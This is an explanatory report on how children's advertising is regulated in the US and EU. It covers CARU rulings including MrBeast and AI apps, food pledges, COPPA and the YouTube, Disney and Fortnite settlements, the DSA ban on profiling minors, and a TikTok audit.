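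Some video descriptions and pinned comments on the channel advertised products unrelated to the video without a clear label, and CARU held that children would not recognise them as advertising. It also objected to a "blind taste test" in which every taster preferred Feastables to "top European chocolates". According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, all the tasters tried the Feastables milk chocolate first, then a dark chocolate, then two other milk chocolates. The company said nobody was meant to take the test seriously, but CARU thought that children would.

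The sweepstakes were more troubling. One offered $10,000 a day for 30 days, under the slogan "MORE BARS = MORE ENTRIES". There was a free way to enter, but only a list of frequently asked questions, linked halfway down the page, mentioned it. CARU concluded that a child could reasonably think she should buy as many as 10 bars a day, or 300 over the whole promotion. A second contest, for Halloween 2024, displayed a countdown timer reading "Time is Running Out". Its rules excluded children under 13, but the entry form collected names, addresses and phone numbers without checking anyone's age.

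The company disputed that children were interacting with the descriptions and comments, and CARU responded by pointing to MrBeast's toy line and animated series. The company said that it disagreed with some of the conclusions, had long since dropped many of the practices, and would take CARU's concerns "under advisement" for future advertisements "which appear in children's media". That promise does not cover the company's own channel if the company does not consider it children's media. BBB National Programs nonetheless reported that the MrBeast team had cooperated to carry out the recommendations. There was no fine, and the decision came more than ten months after the Halloween contest ended.

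### The food pledges

Under a separate scheme, the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, companies pledge not to advertise certain products to children. Ten large food companies joined when it began in November 2006. At first they had to devote only half of their child-directed advertising to healthier products or healthy living, but later they had to devote all of it. Participants also do not advertise in elementary and middle schools. BBB National Programs' *Children's Initiatives* describes a version created in 2016 for smaller confectionery makers, whose members promise not to advertise to children under 13.

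The pledges depend on how healthier food and child-directed advertising are defined. For years each company wrote its own nutrition standard. On television, the scheme now counts a programme as child-directed when children under 13 make up at least 30% of its audience. Ofcom's index restricts programmes once 4- to 15-year-olds make up about 19% of the audience, but still misses the family shows that most British children watch.

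Dale Kunkel, who ran the 1988 host-selling experiment, tested the pledges with two colleagues in a study published in 2015. They compared the food advertised in children's television programmes in 2007, when the pledges were new, with the food advertised in 2013. They used a US government scale that sorts foods into "go", "slow" and "whoa" (foods to eat only once in a while). In 2013, 80.5% of the advertised foods were "whoa" foods, no significant improvement on 2007. Kunkel and his colleagues blamed weak nutrition standards and the many food advertisers that had not joined. An earlier report by Kunkel had found that the share of "whoa" foods fell from 84% in 2005 to 72.5% in 2009.

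The initiative defends its record by saying that members have changed their recipes. Cereal makers' early pledges typically allowed 12 grams of sugar a serving, and a common standard that took effect at the end of 2013 allowed 10. Kunkel's scale cannot show that change, because a sweetened cereal is a "whoa" food either way, and his 2013 sample came too early to test the new standard. Even so, a cereal with 10 grams of sugar in a 30-gram serving is still one-third sugar, and a company that keeps its pledge may advertise it during cartoons. A before-and-after comparison also cannot show what companies would have advertised without the pledges, which could have been worse.

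### CARU and AI products

In May 2024 CARU warned advertisers, toy makers and developers that its guidelines apply to AI and that it would enforce them strictly. BBB National Programs (2024) lists CARU's concerns, including AI-enhanced pictures that exaggerate what a product can do, and avatars or simulated influencers that lead a child to believe she is dealing with a real person. CARU also noted that a company may find it nearly impossible to delete a child's personal information from an AI system when a parent asks.

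Three months later CARU published a decision on KidGeni, a website where children type a description and an AI system turns it into a picture or story. BBB National Programs' *Children's Advertising Review Unit Finds KidGeni in Violation of COPPA* (2024) reports that the site had no privacy policy when the inquiry began. The site also collected personal information without the parental consent that the federal children's privacy law requires for children under 13, and it carried other companies' advertising trackers. CARU told KidGeni to fix these problems and to make sure that nobody used what children typed to train AI models, and KidGeni agreed.

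In February 2025, CARU made similar findings about Buddy AI, a talking robot tutor for children under 12 with 20 million downloads in a year. The company corrected the app during the inquiry (BBB National Programs' *Following Children's Advertising Review Unit Inquiry, Buddy AI Comes into Compliance* (2025)). In a joint case with the NAD over bassinets that use AI to interpret a baby's crying, CARU found no privacy problem because the data never left the device (Mondaq).

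In all three cases, CARU dealt with personal data. It has good reason to start there, since the privacy law is specific and the FTC enforces it. But the decisions do not cover whether Buddy the Robot encourages a 6-year-old to keep playing, or whether an AI character may recommend a product.

The risk matrix that CARU published in October 2025 does cover such questions. BBB National Programs' *Generative AI & Kids* (2025) sorts the risks into eight groups, from misleading advertisements to harm to mental health, and suggests precautions for each. These include telling children clearly that they are communicating with an AI tool, switching off "nudging and notification techniques", and not designing chatbots to mimic human interaction. Taken literally, the last precaution would rule out companion chatbots for children.

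The matrix is advice, though, presented as a set of "considerations and best practices". The working group behind it came from toy, game, television, food, streaming, advertising technology and mobile companies. Engle writes in *From Protecting Kids Online to Regulating AI Companions*, published by BBB National Programs, that the matrix was not designed specifically for chatbots. A 14-year-old is also above CARU's age limit, so whether a chatbot may show them advertisements depends on the AI company's own rules and the law.

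### Speed, scope and who writes the definitions

CARU is faster than most regulators, though still not fast. It decided the MrBeast case less than a year after the Halloween contest, while Quebec took 21 months to get a guilty plea over a sausage commercial and the FCC took more than six years to settle the Hot Wheels case. CARU could also apply its guidelines to generative AI without waiting for a legislature, and it can ask for things that the First Amendment might prevent a government agency from demanding.

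Companies seem to cooperate most readily when the remedy costs them little. KidGeni and Buddy AI had to write notices and ask parents for consent, and neither had much reason to resist. The MrBeast team was less willing to change how it sells chocolate, which matters more to its revenue.

The critics' main complaint is that companies pay CARU to check that they comply with the privacy law. Under this scheme, CARU in 2022 certified Walmart's Universe of Play, a game on the online platform Roblox. Advocacy groups objected that the game was a disguised advertisement. CARU replied that Walmart's logo and branding made its commercial nature clear, and declined to re-examine it. Truth in Advertising (2023), in a letter co-signed by four other groups, pointed out that many unsponsored games on Roblox had the same logo. Children could play in parts of Universe of Play without seeing any branding,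 and wrapped gift boxes in the game opened to reveal advertisements for toys. CARU had ruled against apps that tricked children into opening advertisements. Walmart closed the game in March 2023, and the groups understood that CARU had played no part in the closure.

The letter is one side's account, but CARU had a conflict of interest whatever the details, because it was judging a game it had been paid to approve. It is harder to tell whether CARU generally goes easy on its supporters. None of the companies it criticised in the cases above is on its current list of supporters. But those are only a handful of cases, and CARU also offers to check advertisements before they run, which may keep the companies that use the service out of trouble.

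Supporters also help write the rules. According to an older version of the guidelines, a council of supporting companies "participates in the review and revision" of them (Children's Advertising Review Unit). Companies know their own business and are likely to follow a code they helped draft. The drawback is that the thresholds are lenient. Alcohol companies could follow their code and still advertise in magazines with many readers under 21, and a food company can keep its pledge while advertising sugary cereal to children.

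### When the threat of law made the codes stronger

American companies have tended to tighten their codes when regulators or Congress were watching. Broadcasters cut advertising time in children's programmes in 1972, while the FCC was considering ACT's proposals. In 2005 the FTC and the health department held a workshop on food marketing and childhood obesity, and within weeks the industry council that oversaw CARU announced steps to strengthen it (HispanicAd's *Initiatives To Strengthen Self-Regulation Of Advertising To Children* (2005)). That December the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, urged Congress to legislate if voluntary efforts to improve food advertising on children's television failed. The food pledges followed eleven months later.

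The clearest case came in April 2011, when four federal agencies proposed voluntary nutrition standards for food marketed to children. These were much stricter than the companies' own. In July the food initiative announced that it would replace its members' separate standards with a common one, which was looser than the agencies' version. Congress then told the agencies to do a cost-benefit analysis before going further, and they never finished the standards. Under the threat of government standards, the companies wrote a better code than they had unprompted, and that code helped them argue that the government's version was unnecessary.

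Food companies may face another such threat from a bill to ban junk food advertising to children. In July 2026 the Association of National Advertisers, which led the 1978 lawsuit against the FTC's chairman, joined other groups in opposing it (MediaPost's *Ad Groups Raise Concerns Over Bill Banning Junk Food Ads To Children* (2026)).

State legislatures have moved before the industry on chatbots, and several have already passed laws. BBB National Programs' charitable foundation is recruiting AI developers, consumer brands and mental health professionals to discuss standards for children and teenagers, and argues that the industry cannot wait for lawmakers (Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative*). *AI Chatbot Companions*, by Protzmann, who leads that project, describes a Washington statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It restricts chatbots from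 simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when a minor tries to end a conversation. Companies are free to ignore the risk matrix, but a violation of the statute counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law.

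## Limits on tracking children for advertising in the United States and Europe

CARU applied the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, to KidGeni and Buddy AI. COPPA limits the information companies may collect about children under 13. Because websites and apps use this information to choose advertisements, the law restricts advertising indirectly, but it doesn't limit how many advertisements children see or what those advertisements sell. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) restricts advertising directly.

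### How a privacy law limits advertising

Under COPPA, a company must tell parents what it collects and get their consent before it collects personal information from a child. It must also make a reasonable effort to check that the person consenting is a parent, so a box that any child could tick is not enough. The FTC can seek civil penalties from violators, and state attorneys general can also sue, but not for civil penalties.

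These duties apply in full to a child-directed service, which must treat every visitor as a child. To decide whether a service is child-directed, the FTC considers its subject matter, animated characters, music, the age of its models, its advertising and any reliable evidence about its audience. But a child-directed service whose main audience is not children may ask visitors their ages first and protect only those who say they are under 13.

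A general-audience service, such as a search engine, has these duties only if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child or from users of someone else's child-directed service. The duties don't apply merely because the company should have guessed. This makes it legally safer for a company not to learn its users' ages, which gives it a reason not to ask.

In 2013 the FTC extended the definition of personal information to persistent identifiers, such as a cookie number or a phone's serial number, that can be used to recognise a user over time and across websites. Until then, advertising companies could generally track a child's tablet across the internet without consent if they did not connect it to a name or address. The amended rule still lets a service use identifiers to support its own operation, which includes contextual advertising and limiting how often a viewer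 sees the same commercial, but not behavioural advertising or profiling individuals.

Suppose an 8-year-old watches a video about ponies on her tablet. An advertisement for a toy pony, chosen because of the video, is contextual and needs no consent. If she sees an advertisement for a doll because someone used the tablet to visit a doll site last week, the advertisement is behavioural, and a company covered by COPPA needs her parents' consent first. California's 2026 law on chatbots and children makes the same distinction.

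Limiting tracking rather than content avoids several problems that earlier regulators faced. Officials do not have to decide whether a cereal is healthy or whether a cartoon exists to sell toys. A company that stops tracking children may still run any lawful advertisement, so these limits are probably also easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on commercials. But a child may see just as many advertisements as before, only less closely matched to her, and COPPA does not prohibit a toy company's channel that is in effect one long commercial.

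### What Google knew about YouTube's audience

YouTube, which Google owns, described itself as a general-audience site. In April 2018 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate it. In its complaint, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2018), the coalition pointed out that big advertisers paid Google a premium for guaranteed places on popular channels, many of them children's channels. YouTube also disclosed in its privacy policy that it collected location data and device identifiers.

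The FTC and the New York attorney general sued Google and settled in September 2019. They had to show that YouTube actually knew it was collecting data from viewers of child-directed channels, and much of their evidence came from its own sales material. YouTube had told Mattel that it was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11 against top TV channels" and Hasbro that it was the "#1 website regularly visited by kids". Yet it assured one advertising company that it had no users under 13 and that channels on the site therefore did not need to comply with COPPA.

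Other evidence came from how YouTube handled videos. Slaughter (2019) notes in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* that YouTube ran behavioural advertising on millions of videos that its own system had rated "Y", meaning suitable for ages 0 to 7. Staff picked videos for YouTube Kids, a separate app that complied with COPPA, but the same videos carried behavioural advertising on the main site. Some channel owners had told YouTube that their content was for children, and channels such as Mother Goose Club were obviously for children.

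YouTube and the channel owners earned more from behavioural advertising than from contextual advertising. YouTube kept 45% of a channel's advertising revenue and gave the owner the rest. Owners could switch to contextual advertising, but YouTube warned them that this could "significantly reduce your channel's revenue". Slaughter thought that hardly any would switch.

### The size of the penalty

Google paid $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York, without admitting or denying the allegations. The total of $170 million was almost 30 times the largest previous COPPA penalty, and the FTC's share was the record until the game company Epic agreed to pay $275 million in 2022. The $170 million was about 1.1% of YouTube's 2019 advertising revenue of $15.1 billion (Alphabet, 2020).

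Most of that revenue came from adults' viewing, so a fairer comparison is with what Google earned by tracking children. The FTC's commissioners, who approved the settlement by three votes to two, disagreed about that figure. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, extended revenue data from the investigation over the whole period of the violations and concluded that Google would keep a profit. He noted that in 2012 the FTC had made Google pay more than five times its unjust gains in another privacy case.

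The chairman and another commissioner replied to Chopra in Simons and Wilson (2019), *Statement of Joseph J. Simons & Christine S. Wilson*. They argued that the penalty did exceed the gains, because the only gains that counted came from channels that Google actually knew were for children, and the FTC would have had to prove that knowledge for each channel. Outsiders cannot check either side's calculations because the public version of Chopra's statement redacts his figures. But the disagreement shows how the actual-knowledge test lowers the penalty for a violation, since it excludes money earned from a children's channel unless the FTC can prove that Google knew the channel was for children.

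### The "made for kids" label

The settlement also required YouTube to build a system for channel owners to say whether their content is for children. Since January 2020, YouTube has disabled personalised advertisements and comments on videos that uploaders mark "made for kids", and has not collected personal information from the videos' viewers. The FTC also announced that it would treat each channel as a separate online service, so the owner of a child-directed channel is liable for tracking its viewers even without knowing that they are children.

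Simons and Wilson thought this went further than COPPA, which does not require a platform to ask whether the material it hosts is for children. Slaughter agreed, but she called the order "a fence but one with only three sides" because YouTube did not have to check whether the labels were true. By one estimate, YouTube had more than 23 million channels, many of them small or outside the United States. Slaughter expected the best-known brands to label honestly, since the FTC could easily sue them, and many of the rest to lie for the extra revenue. YouTube could then cite the false label as evidence that it had not known the content was for children.

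She wanted YouTube to run software that would find mislabelled children's videos and switch off behavioural advertising on them. This was feasible because YouTube already sorted videos by age. Simons and Wilson objected that Google could satisfy the requirement with a tool it had put little effort into, and that the tool would wrongly restrict some videos meant for adults. They preferred to inspect channels themselves. They noted that sending a channel a warning letter, with a copy to YouTube, could help establish the platform's actual knowledge.

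The objection about errors has some merit, but a wrongly restricted video loses only some advertising revenue and a few features until somebody corrects the mistake. The FTC's alternative required its own staff to find the offenders among millions of channels. The FCC's task had been easier because it oversaw a few thousand stations, which kept logs and could lose their licences.

### What happened to children's channels

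*COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used data on 5,066 top American YouTube channels to measure the effects of Google's promise to stop personalising ads on children's videos. It compared the change in children's channels after January 2020 with the change in other channels over the same period. For example, if uploads by children's channels had fallen from 100 to 90 while uploads by the others had risen from 100 to 110, this method would attribute the whole gap of 20 to the settlement.

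The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports these effects on children's channels:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Videos produced | down 18% |
| Share of content that was original | down 9% |
| Captions written by hand | down 28% |
| Viewers' ratings | down 9% |
| Views | down 20% |

Creators of children's videos also moved towards making videos for other audiences. Production and viewing became more concentrated among the largest children's channels. The estimated fall in production was 13% in an earlier draft, so this estimate depends somewhat on the method. The fall in views was 20% in both versions.

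These losses are substantial, and they support the argument broadcasters made to the FTC in 1978 that advertising pays for children's programmes. But the study cannot show how much of the decline came from the change to advertising, because YouTube also switched off personalised search and recommendations, subscriber notifications and playlists on the same videos. The FTC's order allowed YouTube to use identifiers to personalise content, though not to build profiles of individuals, so YouTube may have removed more than the law required. Slaughter cited evidence from other websites that behavioural advertising adds less revenue than people had believed, which also suggests that losing the other features contributed to the decline.

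The fall in views is probably the least certain figure. If children who could no longer find their favourite channels watched general-audience channels instead, views in the comparison group rose, and the method made the loss look larger than it was. YouTube could also have tracked those children on the general-audience channels. The study measured channels and did not follow individual children, so it does not show how much tracking the settlement prevented.

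### Disney's mislabelled videos

Disney was the kind of famous brand that Slaughter had expected to label its videos honestly. According to Ferguson (2025), *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, it had uploaded tens of thousands of videos to more than a thousand YouTube channels, which drew over a billion American views in three months of 2020. The FTC alleged that Disney labeled whole channels without checking individual videos. As a result, child-directed clips from films such as *Frozen* and *Toy Story* were labeled "not made for kids" if their channel was, and YouTube collected their viewers' data for targeted advertising.

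In mid-2020 YouTube told Disney that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 Disney videos, but according to the complaint, Disney kept its policy. The mislabelled videos also exposed children to features that YouTube disables on children's videos, including automatic play of videos not made for kids and unrestricted public comments. Disney received a share of YouTube's advertising revenue from the videos and sold some of the advertising itself.

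In September 2025 Disney agreed to a $10 million settlement, which a federal judge later approved. Disney must run a programme for ten years to review whether each video it posts is for children. This is roughly the check that Slaughter had wanted YouTube to make, but it applies to only one company and came five years after YouTube's warning. YouTube's corrections show that a platform can find mislabelled videos without a court order, but also that correcting a few hundred labels does little if the uploader keeps the default that produced them.

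Disney can end the reviews early if YouTube adopts age assurance that can establish the age, or age range, of all its users. Protection would then depend on the viewer's age instead of the video's label, so it would also cover a child watching a comedy made for adults. The drawback is that YouTube would have to estimate every adult's age as well.

### The 2025 rule and AI training

In January 2025 the FTC finished its first major revision of the COPPA rule since 2013. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register that April and took effect in June. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments* (2025).

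The most important change for advertising is that a company now needs a parent's separate consent to disclose a child's information to a third party, such as an advertising network, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Previously, a single consent covered collecting, using and sharing the information. A company may not cut off a child's access because the parent refuses to allow the disclosure, according to JD Supra's *The FTC Finalizes Changes to the COPPA Rule*. A parent can therefore let a child use a drawing app and still forbid the app to share the child's data with advertisers.

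In its commentary on the rule, the FTC said that disclosing a child's information to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral to a service, so companies need separate parental consent for it (Data Protection Report, 2025). The new rule also counts voiceprints and facial templates as personal information and forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely, according to Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025). The rule now covers a talking toy that stores a recording to recognise a child's voice.

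The commentary concerns only disclosure to third parties. The maker of the drawing app needs the separate consent to send children's pictures to an AI company for training, but it can train its own model on them without giving the parent a separate chance to refuse. It still needs the parent's original consent and must delete the pictures once it no longer needs them.

The same problem had come up in the YouTube case. Chopra complained that Google's recommendation system had learned from children's viewing and that the settlement would not undo this. Simons and Wilson replied that COPPA specifically allows a company to analyse how people use child-directed content. Under the 2025 rule, a large company with its own AI models still has an advantage over a small one that has to send its data elsewhere.

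The FTC also dropped a proposal to require parental consent before companies send children push notifications (Bloomberg Government, *FTC Finalizes Children's Privacy Rule Minimizing Data Collection*, 2025). These notifications are a common form of in-product persuasion because they draw children back to an app they have stopped using. The revised rule gives parents more control over which companies receive their child's data, but a notification that uses no outside data can be just as hard for a child to ignore as one that does. The revised rule also keeps the actual-knowledge test.

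### Europe's ban on profiling minors

Article 28(2) of the DSA forbids online platforms from showing a user advertisements based on profiling when the platforms are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour.

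The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors define a minor as anybody under 18, so they cover a 15-year-old, whom COPPA does not protect. The guidelines advise platforms on their broader duty to keep minors safe, and recommend turning off features such as autoplay and push notifications by default for minors. Platforms do not have to follow the guidelines exactly, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has met its duty.

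| | COPPA | DSA, Article 28(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Children under 13 | Minors under 18 |
| What the rule restricts | Collecting personal information | Showing advertisements based on profiling |
| When it applies | Child-directed service, or actual knowledge | Reasonable certainty that the user is a minor |
| Can a parent consent? | Yes | No |
| Contextual advertising | Allowed | Allowed |

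Reasonable certainty is a lower standard than actual knowledge, but a platform whose only evidence of a user's age is a false birthday may not meet it. Some lawyers have also argued that using information a teenager volunteers, such as a stated interest in make-up, is not profiling. Solarova and colleagues reject this because the GDPR defines profiling by what a company does with data, not how it got them. If the lawyers were right, a platform could ask a 14-year-old what she likes and choose advertisements accordingly.

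The more serious gap for influencers' paid posts comes from the DSA's definition of an advertisement, which covers only material that a platform displays in return for payment "specifically for promoting that information". If a cosmetics company pays TikTok to show a 16-year-old a video about its lipstick, the video is an advertisement and TikTok may not use her viewing history to choose it. If the company instead pays an influencer to make the video, and TikTok's recommendation system puts it in her feed because she likes make-up, the ban does not apply, because TikTok received no payment for promoting it.

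Other duties in the DSA have the same limit. A platform must label the advertisements it sells and identify who paid for them. For influencers' paid posts, it only has to give the influencers a tool for labelling them. European consumer law prohibits hidden advertising and direct appeals to children to buy, but it places no general duty on platforms to find unlabelled posts or stop recommending them to minors.

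### The TikTok audit in detail

Solarova and colleagues tried to measure this gap in December 2025. They created pairs of automated TikTok accounts, one with a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and the same single interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). All used TikTok's website through internet connections in Germany, so that European law would apply.

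The researchers spent the first day training TikTok's recommendations on each account's interest. A language model used video descriptions to identify the videos that matched that interest, and the account watched those to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. Over the next ten days, both accounts in each pair scrolled through their feeds at the same time for an hour a day, watching matching videos and skipping the rest. The paired accounts started clean and differed only in age, which made it easier to see what TikTok did differently for minors.

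A second model looked at three frames from each video and sorted the commercial ones into three groups. Formal advertisements carried TikTok's "Ad" or "Sponsored" label. Disclosed advertisements carried a label the creator had added, such as "Paid partnership". Undisclosed advertisements had no label but showed signs of selling, such as a discount code. Only the formal group is advertising under the DSA. Two researchers checked 113 classifications by hand and agreed with about 90%. They dropped the politics accounts, whose feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics that the model could not classify well.

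The remaining six accounts were shown 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 (19%) were commercial. The table shows how many of these matched the account's interest.

| Account | Formal advertisements that matched | Other commercial posts that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, aged 16 | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 |
| Beauty, aged 21 | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 |
| Fitness, aged 17 | none shown | 40 of 45 |
| Fitness, aged 20 | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 |
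| Gaming, aged 16 | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 |
| Gaming, aged 21 | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 |

Some beauty posts would reach any teenager, so the researchers also looked at what the other teenage accounts saw. For the 16-year-old beauty account, 92% of the posts outside the legal definition were about beauty, compared with 6% for the teenage fitness and gaming accounts. The researchers call this difference of 86 percentage points the profiling effect. It was 84 points for the teenage fitness account and 93 for the gaming account. For the formal advertisements shown to adults, which platforms may lawfully personalise, it was 10 to 16 points.

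Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complied with the ban on profiled advertising, but the evidence for that is thin. The three teenage accounts saw only 28 formal advertisements between them, while the adult accounts saw 515. Three of the gaming account's seven advertisements matched its interest, which suggests some profiling, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion either way. The audit does clearly show that TikTok sold much less advertising against teenage accounts, which left little that could be profiled.

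The results for the other posts are much stronger, but the audit does not show that TikTok singled out commercial posts for targeting. TikTok's feed gives users more of what they have watched, so an account that has liked only beauty videos will get beauty videos, including those that sell something. The adult accounts' posts also closely matched their interests. But choosing videos from a record of a teenager's viewing is still profiling as the GDPR defines it, and the teenager gets a personalised sales pitch whether or not TikTok intended one.

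Creators had labelled only 14 of the 237 such posts shown to the teenage accounts. The true number of unlabelled advertisements may be lower than the audit suggests, because neither the model nor the people who checked its work could tell whether a creator had been paid. A girl praising a lipstick she bought herself can look much like one paid by its maker. Still, when the researchers looked by hand at about 50 videos from 15 influencers, some with hundreds of thousands of followers, they found the same failure to use TikTok's labels.

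The share of commercial videos also varied with the teenager's interest. They made up 26% of the teenage beauty account's feed, slightly more than the 23% in its adult partner's, but only 5% to 6% of the teenage fitness and gaming accounts' feeds. The gap in the law therefore probably matters most for viewers of beauty videos. The accounts were simpler than real teenagers because each had a single interest, and none was registered with a false age. TikTok would presumably have treated a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 as an adult.

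The researchers recommend defining advertising by its commercial purpose, as an older EU directive already does, and extending the ban on profiling to everything that definition covers. They also want platforms to find and label commercial posts themselves, and independent auditors to run tests like the researchers' every year. The proposal seems practical, since platforms have more data than outside researchers and can probably detect such posts better. But Simons and Wilson's objection to Slaughter's software applies here too. A detector with 90% accuracy, applied to every video in a minor's feed, would wrongly restrict many ordinary videos.

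### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The proposal would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations for digital services. When EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarised the proposal the next day, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had yet to take positions.

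The proposal's clearest provision on minors is a ban on selling them loot boxes, which are game purchases with random contents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, also reports a blacklist of dark patterns and an off switch for addictive features. The proposal relies heavily on a separate bill, the EU KIDS Act, proposed by the Commission in September. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the two bills are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Both therefore deal with persuasion inside the product, which the DSA's ban on profiled advertising does not address.

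The proposed replacement for the directive would keep the substance of its rules, including the prohibition on hidden advertising. That matters for influencers and the brands that pay them, but the ban on profiling minors is in the DSA, which defines advertisements more narrowly. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome much of the proposal but question its scope and coherence. They also say it remains to be seen how well the proposal would protect consumers dealing with AI agents.

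Penalties could be far larger than in the YouTube case. Companies that break consumer law across borders could face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). For Alphabet in 2019, the maximum would have been about $9.7 billion.

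## Purchases and hidden advertising in children's games and apps

Beales's argument that a truthful cereal commercial isn't unfair depends on a parent controlling the purchase. Games and apps can remove that control. A child may find the advertisement, the product and the buy button on one tablet screen, with a parent's bank card already stored in the account.

For *Advertising in Young Children's Apps* (2019), Meyer, Adkins and colleagues played 135 apps for children aged 5 and under and found some form of advertising in 129 of them (95%). Of the 135 apps, 39 came from a study that tracked what young children used on their families' phones and tablets, and the other 96 were the most downloaded free and paid apps in the "5 and Under" section of Google's app store. The 95% figure depends on a broad definition of advertising that includes any commercial character, so a colouring book of Hello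 Kitty pictures counts even if it sells nothing else. Such characters appeared in 65 of the apps.

The narrower categories are harder to dispute. Video advertisements interrupted play in 35% of the apps, and some would not close until the child had watched to the end or tried the advertised game. In 7%, designers had disguised an advertisement as part of the game. In *Talking Tom*, a present dropped from the ceiling, and tapping it brought up an invitation to watch videos. Pop-up advertisements appeared in 46 of the 85 free apps but in only 1 of the 50 paid ones.

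Some characters promoted purchases themselves, which American television rules against host-selling would not allow. Barbie encouraged players to use dresses and shoes that they had to buy first. In *Strawberry Shortcake Bake Shop*, the heroine offered a free tool and a locked one, and always praised the locked one. When the researchers bought the locked tools, they found that the free wooden knife took many strokes to cut a cake, while the paid metal knife took one swipe. Her praise was accurate because the designers had made the free tool tedious to use, so a regulator would struggle to call it deceptive.

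*Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* reports that, among apps played by 160 children with an average age of 4, 18.8% used characters or influencers to promote purchases and 24.8% used them to prolong play. The earlier study by Meyer and colleagues did not count characters that urged purchases. One game notified absent players that "people are protesting your absence!", and some chatbots now use similar pleas. These counts show what the apps contained, but not how often children gave in.

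### Apple, Google and Amazon

The FTC targeted the billing rather than the characters, as it had with the Popeye telephone lines in the early 1990s. It first acted against the three companies whose app stores processed children's purchases and kept 30% of the money.

Apple settled with the FTC in January 2014. According to the FTC's complaint, when a parent typed a password to approve one purchase, the child could buy more without it for 15 minutes, and Apple did not tell parents this. One mother reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game *Tap Pet Hotel*. Google, which settled that September, had at first required no password. It later introduced one, but entering it allowed further purchases for 30 minutes, which Google did not disclose. Google's staff called the resulting complaints "friendly fraud" and "family fraud".

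In both cases the FTC argued that the practice was unfair because parents lost money, they could not avoid a charge they did not know was possible, and the lack of warning benefited nobody. Joshua Wright, the commissioner who voted against the Apple settlement, disputed the last point. He argued that the window spared millions of customers from retyping passwords, and that the FTC had not weighed this convenience against the losses of a tiny share of them. But Apple could have kept the window, and its convenience, while adding a sentence to explain it.

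Amazon contested the FTC's case in court. It had launched in-app purchases in 2011 without requiring a password, then required one only for charges above $20. In April 2016 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that billing parents without their informed consent was unfair. Amazon pointed out that it gave refunds to customers who complained, but the judge answered that many never noticed the charges and that the time others spent seeking refunds was a further injury. He later rejected both the FTC's request for a $26.5 million lump sum and Amazon's offer to repay customers in gift cards, and ordered a claims process instead.

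| Company and year of outcome | Money | What reached consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2014 | At least $32.5 million | Refunds on request, with any shortfall going to the FTC |
| Google, 2014 | At least $19 million | Refunds on request, with any shortfall going to the FTC |
| Amazon, 2017 | No fixed sum | Refunds on request, from more than $70 million of eligible charges |
| Epic Games, 2022 | $245 million | About $198 million sent out by June 2025 |
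| Cognosphere (*Genshin Impact*), 2025 | $20 million | No refunds, because the money was a penalty |

The sums for the first three companies are easy to misread because families got money back only if they asked. As part of an earlier private lawsuit, Apple had already emailed 28 million customers who had bought something inside a children's game. Tim Cook, its chief executive, told employees that the company had received 37,000 claims, about one for every 750 customers emailed. Some families had presumably approved their purchases, and others may not have thought a few dollars worth claiming.

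All three cases also changed the design of the app stores. Apple and Google had to obtain express, informed consent before charging for anything inside an app. Amazon had already changed its practices by the time it lost, so the judge saw no need for an order.

### Fortnite's purchase button

*Fortnite*, made by Epic Games, is free to play and earns its money from costumes and dances that players buy with a currency called V-Bucks. In December 2022 Epic agreed to two settlements with the FTC, the $275 million penalty under COPPA and a $245 million settlement over purchases.

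The second case concerned dark patterns, design choices that impair a user's ability to decide freely. The FTC alleged that a "counterintuitive, inconsistent, and confusing button configuration" let players incur charges by pressing a single button. Players could buy an item by accident while waking the game from sleep mode, while it was loading, or while trying to preview the item. Until 2018, Epic also saved a parent's card after one use, and children could then spend on it without asking. Epic received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges.

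Epic made it harder to get a refund than to make a purchase. According to the FTC, it hid the refund request button under the "Settings" tab. If a customer disputed a charge with their card company, Epic locked the account, and the customer lost access even to what they had paid for willingly. The FTC treated the unauthorised charges and the lockouts as unfair.

The order bars Epic from charging players without their "affirmative consent", as quoted by Insider Gaming, and from locking out customers for disputing charges. Epic said that by the time it settled, it had made players hold the purchase button down instead of tapping it, and had added instant cancellation. These changes make buying slightly slower but don't affect what the game sells or how attractive it looks.

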